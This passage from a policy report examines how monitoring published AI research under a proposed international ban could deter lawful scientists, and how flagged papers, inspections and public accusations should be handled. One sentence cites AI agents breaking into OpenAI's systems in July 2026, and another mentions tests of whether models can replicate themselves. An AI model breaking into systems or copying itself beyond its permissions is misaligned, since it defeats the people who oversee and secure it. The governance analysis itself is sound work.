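*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. Forty-two percent were afraid of doing research, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought of leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for them.

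These figures are probably too high. The respondents were volunteers, not a random sample, and Xie and colleagues warn that both likely biases exaggerate the Initiative's effect. Respondents also had other reasons to be afraid, since 83 percent had been insulted outside work in the previous year. But two similar surveys gave consistent results, and the respondents' reasons fit the mechanism closely. Among the 445 who intended to avoid federal grants, 84 percent feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures. Engineers and computer scientists were among the most likely to avoid grants, and that difference disappeared once Xie and colleagues accounted for fear.

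People do not always act on such intentions, but some scientists did leave. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions reports that departures rose 75 percent after 2018, with two-thirds of those who left going to China. The number returning to China had already been growing for years, so the Initiative can't account for all of the increase. Song-Chun Zhu, an AI researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, went back and became dean of an AI institute at Peking University. If a monitoring programme drove such people abroad, its staff might know less about their work than before.

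*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) measures scientists' publications rather than their feelings. In 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began asking universities to investigate scientists' undisclosed foreign support. The study compares 35,140 US life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. If the two groups' publications would otherwise have followed similar trends, any gap that opened after 2018 would be due to the investigations.

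Scientists with Chinese collaborators published about 2 percent fewer papers than expected in the medical literature, and citations to their work fell by about 10 percent. The gap appeared in 2019, before the pandemic. By July 2021, known cases involved only 214 scientists, so NIH had not investigated most of the people whose output fell. The decline was no worse at universities whose cases had reached the press than at others.

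This pattern is consistent with a chilling effect, but fear was not the only cause. In interviews with 12 scientists, Jia and colleagues also heard about suspended funding and lost access to students and laboratories in China. Two of the 12 had lost NIH money for several years. Others said they could legally continue to work with Chinese colleagues but that any reporting mistake might bring intense scrutiny.

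These investigations resemble the monitoring of AI research in that officials compared scientists' public work with their declarations. But a biologist could avoid trouble by dropping a collaborator, and several changed research direction as a result, whereas an AI researcher who feared a ban on certain topics would have to drop the topic itself.

#### Biologists and dual-use rules

Biology has had guidance on dual-use research for years, but surveys of biologists provide more evidence about awareness than about fear. *Unmet Expectations* (Greene, Relman and Palmer, 2025) surveyed 127 life scientists at one US university in early 2022. Most of the non-faculty researchers had never or almost never considered that somebody might misuse their laboratory's materials or published results. Only 7 percent of those asked had received training on the risks of releasing information. Yet 93 percent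 at least slightly agreed that considering those risks was unofficially their responsibility. Different parts of the sample answered different questions, so each percentage comes from a few dozen people.

*One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 randomly chosen life-science journals. Only 7.7 percent of the 155 that replied had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts. David Resnik, who helped run the survey, thought most scientists wanted to publish "without worrying about red tape or political controversy".

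Stricter rules on handling dangerous microbes have caused more concern. According to *Pathogen Security*, Casadevall and Relman suggested that the US rules might hinder research on countermeasures and so leave society more vulnerable. Their warning is plausible, but it does not describe a measured effect.

Rules that scientists hardly think about are unlikely to frighten many of them, but they also do little to prevent harm. A ban on some AI research would get far more attention, especially if it carried criminal penalties, so it would be risky to assume that AI researchers would react as calmly as biologists have.

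#### Wartime patent secrecy

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders, about one for every 25 patent applications. An inventor who received one could neither appeal nor disclose the invention, and the penalties for disobeying soon included up to two years in prison. The orders were bans, but companies' behavior after the war looks more like a chilling effect.

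Gross (2022, *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*) found that firms with a larger share of their wartime patent applications under secrecy orders were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields. The effect lasted until at least 1960, although officials had lifted nearly all the orders in 1945. It was strongest among small firms and firms without government research contracts. These firms published fewer inventions either because they stopped inventing or because they only stopped applying for patents. Gross can't be sure which, but suspects that they cut back on research.

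Secrecy also hurt other inventors. Because most secrecy orders ended on the same day, inventions filed early in the war stayed secret longest. Among firms without government contracts, secret inventions filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, after adjusting for field and year. The difference came mainly from citing patents filed three or four years after the original. Gross infers that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-up inventions but did not make people permanently forget the originals.

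This study provides the strongest evidence of lasting harm, but it examines actual suppression, which affects authors much more than a monitor that only reads papers would. It is more relevant to what might happen if monitors' findings regularly led governments to suppress work.

#### AI researchers

Nobody appears to have measured whether monitoring deters AI researchers from publishing. Field and colleagues heard concern about drawing red lines too early, but it was about a future ban and is not evidence that anyone withheld a paper.

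AI researchers may be harder to deter than biologists because preprints are quick to post and many AI researchers feel strongly about openness. But they may also be easier to deter, because an AI researcher who finds publishing risky can often take a well-paid job at a company that would not have let the paper out anyway. A biologist who depended on federal grants had much more to lose by not publishing. A reasonable guess is that the average effect would be small, as in the studies of internet users, but large among people working close to the prohibited line, whose papers a monitor most needs.

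### Legal precedents

The United States has tried several ways to keep dangerous knowledge out of print. The most sweeping is in the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, a rule lawyers call "born secret".

In 1979 the government used the doctrine against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from unclassified sources and interviews. In *United States v. The Progressive*, a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication, reasoning that free speech could not cover information that might destroy the right to life. While the case was on appeal, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case before a higher court ruled, and the magazine published the article.

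The case is a discouraging precedent for containing an AI method by court order, because the government could restrain one magazine but not other people who could work out much the same thing. It also shows that, to prove a paper contains forbidden knowledge, prosecutors may have to explain in public why that knowledge is dangerous. Partly for this reason, governments rarely prosecute people for disclosing restricted nuclear data.

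Patent secrecy continued in peacetime under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Secrecy orders now last one year unless an agency renews them, and inventors can appeal. The Patent Office issued 1,171 orders between 2005 and 2015 out of 5.8 million applications, or about one per 5,000 applications. This rate is far below the wartime rate, which may explain why few inventors worry about secrecy orders.

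Cryptography is the closest parallel to AI, because academics and companies were developing a technology that a government had regarded as its own domain. In 1978, the Patent Office put a secrecy order on an invention by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and withdrew it within months after a public outcry. An expert group then proposed a compromise. From the early 1980s, authors could send cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing, and the agency could ask for changes but not require them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

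In 1989, Xerox submitted a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the two students from the 1977 meeting, for voluntary review and agreed to withhold it when the NSA objected. Someone gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

In the 1990s, the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student, that he needed an arms-export licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. Bernstein sued. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The court later withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

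#### US constitutional limits on an AI research ban

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies these precedents to AI. The institute, which also published the draft agreement, describes the paper as a starting point because the topic lies outside the supervising team's expertise.

Mark thinks courts would probably protect the algorithms used to train models, because engineers write, read and discuss them, much as Bernstein's readers could discuss his code. A trained model's parameters are different because they are machine instructions that nobody reads line by line. By this reasoning, a paper would have more protection than a downloadable model, although a monitor might care more about the model.

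If the government classified some AI research and tried to stop its publication, courts would treat this as a prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication, which is almost always unconstitutional. In the 1971 case over the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, Supreme Court justices required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979, the government could point to the known power of the hydrogen bomb, but Mark notes that the government had no comparable demonstration for AI. The agents that broke into OpenAI's systems in July 2026 are better evidence than Mark had, but they still fall far short of the Pentagon Papers standard.

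A licensing system would have a better chance in court, especially if it targeted dangerous behaviour by models rather than the ideas in papers. When a licensing scheme restricts speech, courts expect it to set clear standards, decide quickly, give applicants access to a judge and require the government to justify each refusal. These requirements would probably apply to official review of AI papers before publication, one of the mechanisms Scher lists.

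Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, adds that restrictions on AI may raise free-speech issues when they affect human readers, not only human authors. On this view, a ban on publishing a training method would also have to be justified to the people who wanted to read about it.

None of these protections covers monitoring itself. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), plaintiffs argued that the US Army's collection of information about civilians was chilling their speech. The Supreme Court refused to rule on the merits because they had shown no specific harm, only a "subjective 'chill'". It relied on *Laird* in 2013 when it dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance. A monitor that reads published papers intrudes less than either programme did. If a private group or international body did the monitoring, the First Amendment would not apply, because it binds only governments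 in the United States.

American authors would therefore have strong protection against an order not to publish, but almost none against monitoring that scared them out of publishing. They would have to rely on its designers to avoid that effect.

### What monitors and safety researchers would lose

A monitor might not notice that it was deterring researchers from publishing lawful work. In the earlier example of a narrowed search, 2,000 papers on training methods include two violations, and the screen produces about 20 false flags. If fear of the monitor halved the number of lawful papers, the false flags would fall to about 10, and the share of flags that are correct would rise from 8 to 15 percent. Anyone who judged the screen by that share would conclude that it had improved.

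But authors who break the rule by mistake also work close to what it prohibits, so they are likely to be among those who stop publishing. If one of the two violators stopped, the share of correct flags would fall back to about 8 percent. The monitor would have half as many violations to find, and officials could easily take its lighter workload as a sign that the ban was working.

Lawful papers are also useful to monitors. If researchers published fewer of them, the catalogue of known methods that inspectors need would have gaps, and monitors would find it harder to tell why a research group had stopped publishing, because it might have done so only on the advice of a cautious university lawyer.

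Monitoring would discourage some independent safety research. Much of what the public knows about models' dangerous abilities comes from researchers outside AI companies who set out to demonstrate them, including the teams that tested whether models could replicate themselves. Their papers look alarming in a search, so they would have more reason than most to worry about being flagged. If they stopped publishing, the companies that sell the models would be the main source of evidence about the models' dangers. Fewer people could then contradict a company that understated those dangers or exaggerated them to win favorable regulations.

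It is uncertain how long the chilling effect would last. Some researchers have argued that chilling effects online fade as people get used to being watched, but Penney found a lasting change, and the wartime patent effects persisted for 15 years. Fear might fade if several years passed without anyone suffering for lawful work, but one badly handled case could revive it, as the arrest of Gang Chen did among scientists of Chinese descent.

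### Findings that should stay unpublished

There may still be good reasons to withhold some research. If someone published a way to make powerful models on 16 H100 chips, which the draft agreement lets people own without monitoring, the paper could not be recalled. Secrecy can also work. Gross tracked how often new technical words from the titles of secret wartime patents appeared in other patents and in millions of scanned books. The words were no more common than those from ordinary patents until the secrecy orders ended in 1945, and then their use jumped.

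Supporters of a ban also doubt that it would give governments much more power. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page accompanying the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls a ban on one research programme "a drop in the bucket" and compares it with the ban on chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues likewise describe their research restrictions as narrowly targeted.

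The comparison with chemical weapons is weaker on chilling effects, which depend more on how many lawful researchers do work resembling prohibited research than on how many things governments already regulate. Few civilian chemists do anything that resembles work on nerve agents, so the ban frightens few of them. Many AI researchers, by contrast, work on making agents more capable or training more efficient.

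Meanwhile, many of the people who worry most about AI want companies to disclose more. A developer can meet both demands by reporting what its agents did and who approved their work while withholding the training method.

Other researchers can't fully check a result if its method is withheld. This would affect academic authors more than companies, because academic careers depend on work that others can repeat. Authors could give the method to an independent reviewer, but somebody would have to decide which methods were too dangerous to print. Such decisions may not be obvious or stable, since the advisory board in the bird flu case reversed its advice within about four months.

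Monitoring published research discourages openness, because only groups that publish expose themselves to flags. Disclosure rules would correct this unfairness by requiring every organisation above a certain size to report the same facts, whether or not it publishes. The most secretive companies could then no longer avoid questions by staying silent.

### Remedies for authors

Each proposed remedy should make wrongful flags less likely, reduce the harm they cause, or make scrutiny depend less on publishing.

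Narrow definitions make chilling effects less likely. Lists of what is clearly allowed, such as testing existing public models in an isolated environment, might be the most useful because authors can check them quickly. Permitting all small experiments would be simpler, but about half of the innovations Barnett studied came from small experiments, so a ban with that exemption would lose much of its purpose. Clear wording also can't remove the fear of honest mistakes, which are possible even on a clear form. In Xie and colleagues' survey, most of the scientists who meant to avoid federal grants feared liability for mistakes in forms.

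The definitions should also exclude an author's origin as an indicator. Among the scientists Jia and colleagues interviewed, those of Chinese heritage felt the chilling effect more acutely than the others. Krawec's proposed database would tag items by country, which helps determine whose rules apply, but using the tag to raise an author's suspicion score would repeat the mistake of the China Initiative.

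Advance rulings let authors settle doubts before they take a risk. The draft agreement's Research Controls division would answer authors' questions, but asking must not be more dangerous than publishing. Merkle's paper got into difficulty because Xerox had submitted it for review. It would help if the division could not use a question as evidence against the person who asked it, and if a paper counted as permitted when the division had not replied within, say, 30 days. The deadline might let a dangerous paper through when the division was overloaded. Without a deadline, though, the division could in effect ban a paper by not replying, and would not have to justify the ban. An American court would probably object to that.

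Protecting authors who act in good faith reduces the consequences they face for a mistake. In US aviation, a pilot who reports an accidental breach of the rules to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate breaches. A similar rule for AI research could protect authors who described their work honestly, answered questions and stopped when asked. It should cover only what the paper fairly discloses, or a team could publish a harmless fragment and claim immunity for the rest.

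Authors would also have to believe in the protection. An assurance of privacy had no effect in Karpa's experiment, but the participants lived in an authoritarian state and had good reason to doubt it. Authors would probably find a legal protection they could rely on in court more convincing than a promise from the monitor.

The last remedy is to monitor organisations instead of individuals. A university or company could register its projects, take responsibility for its papers and pay any penalty, and it would have lawyers to argue about what the prohibition covers. Inspectors would visit whether or not it published, so its researchers would gain little by withholding their work.

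In the NIH investigations, the agency wrote to universities rather than to individual scientists, but the universities then put pressure on the scientists. Some lost their jobs, and others had to consult administrators constantly about changing rules. Monitoring organisations instead of individuals would protect authors only if the rules also forbade employers to punish them for honest mistakes.

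It would not help researchers who have no employer, and a monitor would still have to read their papers. These researchers would depend most on the protection for good-faith authors, since they would have nobody else to answer a monitor's questions or pay for a lawyer.

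## What should follow when a paper is flagged

A flag means only that somebody should look more closely at the paper. In the earlier example of 20,000 papers, more than 99 percent of flags fell on lawful work. The monitor should therefore begin with responses that put almost no burden on an innocent author, and use harsher ones only as the evidence gets stronger.

Decision theory has a simple rule for how much evidence a response needs. Let *B* be the good it does if the paper really reports a breach, *C* the harm it does if the paper is lawful, and *p* the probability of a breach. On average, the response does more good than harm when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as:

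*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a polite email does 19 units of good when there is a breach and 1 unit of harm when there isn't, a monitor should send it when the chance of a breach is above 5 percent. A surprise inspection disrupts a laboratory and may expose its secrets. If it does 100 units of good when there is a breach and 300 units of harm when there isn't, a monitor should inspect only when the chance is above 75 percent. These numbers are invented. Someone who thinks a breach could lead to human extinction would assign a far larger benefit to catching one, and would inspect on much weaker evidence.

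### From a closer look to an inspection

**Checking the paper.** A flag is enough reason for a monitor to check a paper and the code or model released with it, because the monitor can do this confidentially. The monitor should first confirm who wrote the paper, using contact details from the university's own website, since a forger controls the addresses in a forged paper. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, written for an IAEA symposium, warns that accidental errors can mislead analysts too.

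Real authors may also exaggerate. A practitioner told Bollinger and colleagues that dramatic stories about AI often serve companies' commercial interests, and gave the example of a social network for AI agents where people apparently ran or directed many of the accounts. Running the released code would show whether a result is real, but rerunning a prohibited training method could breach the ban. Monitors would need an exemption or have to make do with reading the code and logs.

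**Asking the authors.** If the check leaves a doubt that the authors could settle, the monitor should ask them privately. In the earlier example, a flag alone meant a 1 percent chance of a breach, which is too low for an email by the rule above, but evidence in the code raised it to 15 percent. Asking gives the authors their first chance to show that they are complying. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this cooperative verification, as distinct from unilateral verification, which works without the other side's help.

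The reviewer of the invented preprint from Dublin and Singapore wanted to know whether the team had counted 50 nights of training as one run. The team might reply that it had counted them as 50, and correct its entry in the register. Or it might show that the released code was a later version and that the real experiment started a new model each night, which would settle this question. If the team didn't reply, that would be weak evidence, because students graduate and emails go to spam, so the monitor should try a second author and the university.

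Asking a question also warns a violator, who could delete any records the monitor has not saved. If there are already signs of deliberate concealment, the monitor should go straight to the authority.

**Consulting experts.** Independent experts can help when the authors' reply leaves open a technical question whose answer would change the outcome, such as whether a 30 percent saving in computing is "dramatic". At least two should answer separately, and none should be a rival or collaborator of the authors. Bollinger and colleagues recommend Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, an intelligence technique in which analysts list the plausible explanations and look for evidence that would distinguish them. The preprint's vague register entry fits both an honest miscount and deliberate evasion, so it doesn't help choose between them. Old code showing that the team had planned one long run, then split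 it up after reading the rules, would be much stronger evidence of evasion.

The monitor should inform the authority once it judges a breach more likely than not and can identify the rule, the act, the date and the country responsible. Its report should include the authors' reply and the views of any expert who disagreed. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the national agencies of Ireland and Singapore could handle this case. The team's mistake would put either government in breach only if that government had failed in its duty to prevent such work.

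Some papers need a faster response. If a preprint explains how to train a powerful model on chips that people are allowed to own without monitoring, the monitor should call the authority the same day, even if it is unsure whether anyone has broken a rule.

**Seeking an inspection.** An inspection needs both strong evidence of a breach and a reason to think inspectors would find something that questions and documents could not reveal.

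### Disputes and inspections under the draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a fast procedure for disputes between governments. A government that suspects a breach notifies the other government, the Executive Council and the head of the technical body. The other government has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to clarify. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days, but Scher and colleagues chose a shorter limit because digital developments spread quickly.

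A five-day deadline makes sense for a training run in progress. For a paper about finished work, it could force a government to answer before its agency has found the authors, and an honest mistake in a hurried answer might look like a lie.

If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the Council can share what it knows and have the technical body gather documents or hold closed sessions with experts. The government that raised the concern can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The inspection requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities" and the consent of every Council member, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own laboratories. The draft models these inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which a country facing inspection cannot block.

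Once the Council approves an inspection, the country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both governments must approve the inspectors, who may share only information relevant to the agreement. Each country can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the Council changes the limit.

Flagged papers could easily use up this allowance. Even the narrowed search in the earlier example produced about 20 false flags a year. If they all came from one country and each led to an inspection, inspectors would spend the whole year visiting lawful teams. Planted preprints could use up the allowance even faster.

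If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. The draft also allows countries to use cyberattacks and military strikes against projects to build superintelligence, as a last resort and on "credible evidence". The Council reviews such attacks, but the draft does not require countries to get its approval first. Misreading a paper could therefore do much more damage than causing an unnecessary inspection.

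#### Whether papers alone could justify an inspection

The draft does not define "credible information", so the Council could order an inspection because of a single paper, but it should rarely do so. If the authors openly describe a forbidden training run, they have already admitted what inspectors would look for, and the national agency can ask for their logs. If the paper is ambiguous, asking the authors a question takes much less effort than an inspection.

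The strongest case for an inspection would be a paper whose results required far more hardware than its authors had declared. Suppose the experiments needed 1,000 H100 chips, the laboratory had registered 50, and neither the authors nor their government would say where the rest were. Inspectors could then look for the missing chips, but the case would rest on the register and the refusals to explain as well as on the paper.

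In Egypt's case too, the IAEA had grounds for concern beyond the nuclear publications described earlier. Arms Control Today reports that the agency asked Egypt in 2001 about traces of nuclear material from shielded rooms of a kind useful for separating plutonium, and that Egypt replied in 2003.

For most AI research, searching computers would be more useful than visiting a building, because the evidence is in code and experiment logs. Scher suggests international search warrants that cover files and computers as well as property. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve them. This seems better suited to flagged papers than the Council's procedure, because a judge weighing the evidence would have no laboratory of their own to protect.

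### Who should do the monitoring

Four kinds of monitor could do some or all of this work.

| Monitor | Access | Incentives | Legitimacy | Main risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers | Public documents only | Free to criticise governments, but may want attention or depend on funders | Rests on their record and methods | Accusing people publicly on weak evidence |
| Treaty body | Public documents, declarations and inspections | Reluctant to offend member states | Strongest among countries that joined | Delaying or burying findings |
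| National agencies | Public documents, domestic records and intelligence | Strict with rivals, lenient with their own companies | Strong at home, weak abroad | Spying and persecution |
| AI security institutes | Public documents and some unreleased models | Need companies' cooperation | Technical skill and government backing | Protecting the companies they test |

Independent researchers are the most willing to embarrass the powerful, but they don't always look where the problems are. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a Princeton University workshop, describes how civilian monitoring of nuclear activity is concentrated in the United States and, to a lesser extent, Western Europe. Analysts there tend to study countries that already worry Washington and its allies, and to treat secrecy as a sign of guilt. Their findings prompt news coverage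 and calls for investigation, which raise new questions about the same countries. People monitoring AI research from California could treat Chinese laboratories the same way and overlook similar work at companies that employ their friends.

A treaty body can compare papers with declarations, but its members are also the governments it monitors. Goldschmidt, the former IAEA official, criticised the agency's reporting on Egypt, for example. Environmental samples taken there in 2007 contained particles of highly enriched uranium, but the agency left them out of that year's annual safeguards report and mentioned them in the 2008 report without identifying their source. Goldschmidt expected that member states who shared his concerns would probably keep quiet.

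National agencies have the most power to investigate, but the China Initiative showed how badly they can use it. AI security institutes, which governments set up to test advanced models, have more technical skill. Bollinger and colleagues say the UK institute has won enough trust from developers to test models before release, which no other independent body had managed. But the institutes can't order a company to stop, and they depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine. An institute would be a good source of experts to assess a flagged paper, though it might hesitate to report a company whose next model it hoped to test.

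Dividing the work therefore makes sense. Independent researchers could check papers and question authors, with help from the institutes. National agencies could investigate, and a treaty body could handle disputes between countries.

#### Paying for independent monitors

Bollinger and colleagues propose an international body that would monitor AI systems for loss of control and leave regulation and emergency response to others. They call sustained funding from outside the AI industry the most valuable structural change. The monitor has to be free to criticise leading companies and has to hire people those companies could pay far more. Bollinger and colleagues suggest that charitable foundations provide most of the money, about $50 million over the first two or three years.

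Their argument applies equally to monitors of published research, who would judge papers from the same companies. Donations of computing power are a subtler problem, because a monitor that needs a company's chips is badly placed to investigate that company. Bollinger and colleagues would accept such donations under explicit agreements that gave the company no say over what the monitor studied or published. They would be just as wary of company money that arrives through a foundation.

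Bollinger and colleagues admit that foundations have faults too. Voters can't remove them, they can change their priorities quickly, and those that fund AI safety are mostly American. They also have their own views about AI risk. A monitor that depended on supporters of a ban might feel pressure to find violations, just as one that depended on AI companies might feel pressure to overlook them. Bollinger and colleagues would cap the share of funding from any one funder or region and add money from groups of governments.

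### Accusing people in public

An independent monitor could publish an accusation at any time, without going through the steps above. Open-source investigators have done serious harm this way. According to Scientific American, they blamed innocent people for the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. During the war in Ukraine, researchers investigating war crimes made an error that exposed an innocent man's identity and address. In the Stanley Center's *Feeling the Burden* (2022), an analyst describes wondering "am I endangering someone?" after posting on Twitter in the heat of the moment.

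The Open Nuclear Network, a group that studies nuclear issues using public information, has published principles for avoiding such mistakes and invited others in the field to use them. Its *Code Of Ethics* (2020) requires staff to put accuracy before speed, separate fact from opinion, review each other's work, correct errors promptly and prominently, and weigh the public's need for information against potential harm. The principle most relevant to monitors of research is that information is not ethical to publish just because it is legal to access. *Navigating Ethical Dilemmas in Open Source Information Analysis* (Laderman, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proposed a code for official verification organisations as well as private groups.

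A monitor that followed these principles might report that "a preprint describes a run of 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP that is not in the register". It would not write that the team had broken the treaty, because only the authority could decide that. The network also anonymises personal data, but this would do little to protect a paper's authors, because anyone could identify them by searching for a quoted sentence. The safest course is to say nothing publicly about an individual paper until the authority has reached a decision.

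The code has a weakness as a model, because a researcher harmed by a false accusation would have no independent person to appeal to under it. It is presented as a guide, and the network's director decides what to publish when a dilemma arises. A monitor of AI research should provide an independent person to hear appeals.

#### A public list of worrying papers

A public list of flagged papers would let outsiders check whether a monitor was treating some countries unfairly. It could also help people who wanted to do prohibited research. The papers would already be public, but the list would save these people much of the work of finding the important ones among more than 100,000 a year.

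A nuclear analyst faced a similar problem after North Korea released photographs of a purported warhead in 2017. According to the Stanley Center's *Ethics in the Age of OSINT Innocence* (2020), the analyst worked out the object's measurements and then withheld them because they could help someone design a weapon. Few people could have worked out the measurements from the public photographs.

Language models weaken this argument, since a violator could use one to search for promising papers. A list checked by experts would still be more reliable, and the monitor has little to gain by publishing it. It could instead publish the number of flags by country, type of research and outcome, and let independent auditors see the full list. Similarly, Bollinger and colleagues publish the general framework of their methods but reserve detailed detection signatures for restricted groups of practitioners.

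### How much doubt to accept

From 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests, and they argued for years about how many inspections it needed. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so the Western governments wanted inspectors to visit some of the suspicious sites.

In the early 1960s the United States usually proposed 20 inspections a year. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, explain that this was meant as a 20 percent sample of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such events a year. Suppose that ten of the 100 were secret tests and that inspectors chose sites at random. They would have had a 90 percent chance of visiting at least one test with 20 inspections, 53 percent with seven, and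 27 percent with three. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious events, but fewer inspections would still have left more doubt.

The two sides' proposed numbers of inspections moved closer over time. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) offered eight to ten inspections and tried to correct a Soviet belief that an American negotiator had offered two to four. The negotiator had discussed the matter informally without an interpreter, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. By February 1963 the Americans were asking for seven, and the Soviets were offering two or three. Burr and Montford found that Kennedy would have accepted six or even five if the two sides had agreed on how inspections would work.

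Seismology could help estimate the chance of catching a violation, but it could not determine what chance was good enough. War on the Rocks describes both governments' numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. Some American officials would have settled for an imperfect system that made cheating risky, while conservative senators wanted an ironclad one. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought the United States would face more risk without a treaty than with one.

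Inspections also had drawbacks for the country being inspected. Khrushchev called them a cover for spying, and later wrote that inspectors would have discovered the Soviet Union's "relatively weak position". In July 1963 he withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The three governments then signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater but did not limit underground tests, which became routine. The demand for seven inspections rather than three, to be more certain about underground tests, was one obstacle to limiting them. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, and American military chiefs wanted to keep testing.

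Better technology may not make such disputes over AI easier to settle. War on the Rocks points out that the AI tools that help detect a forbidden training run can also infer a laboratory's secrets from the same evidence, especially when that evidence is combined with the laboratory's publications and hiring. A government might therefore accept fewer inspections as its rivals' tools improve.

The political choices in the draft agreement are what counts as "credible information", which it leaves undefined, and the limit of 20 inspections. If the Council inspected only cases with a 75 percent chance of a breach, it would disturb one lawful team for every three violators. If it inspected cases with a 10 percent chance, it would disturb nine lawful teams for every violator. Reviewers can estimate the chance of a breach, but governments have to decide how many lawful teams they are willing to disturb.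 They would do better to decide this before the first paper is flagged, while none of them knows whose laboratory it will come from.
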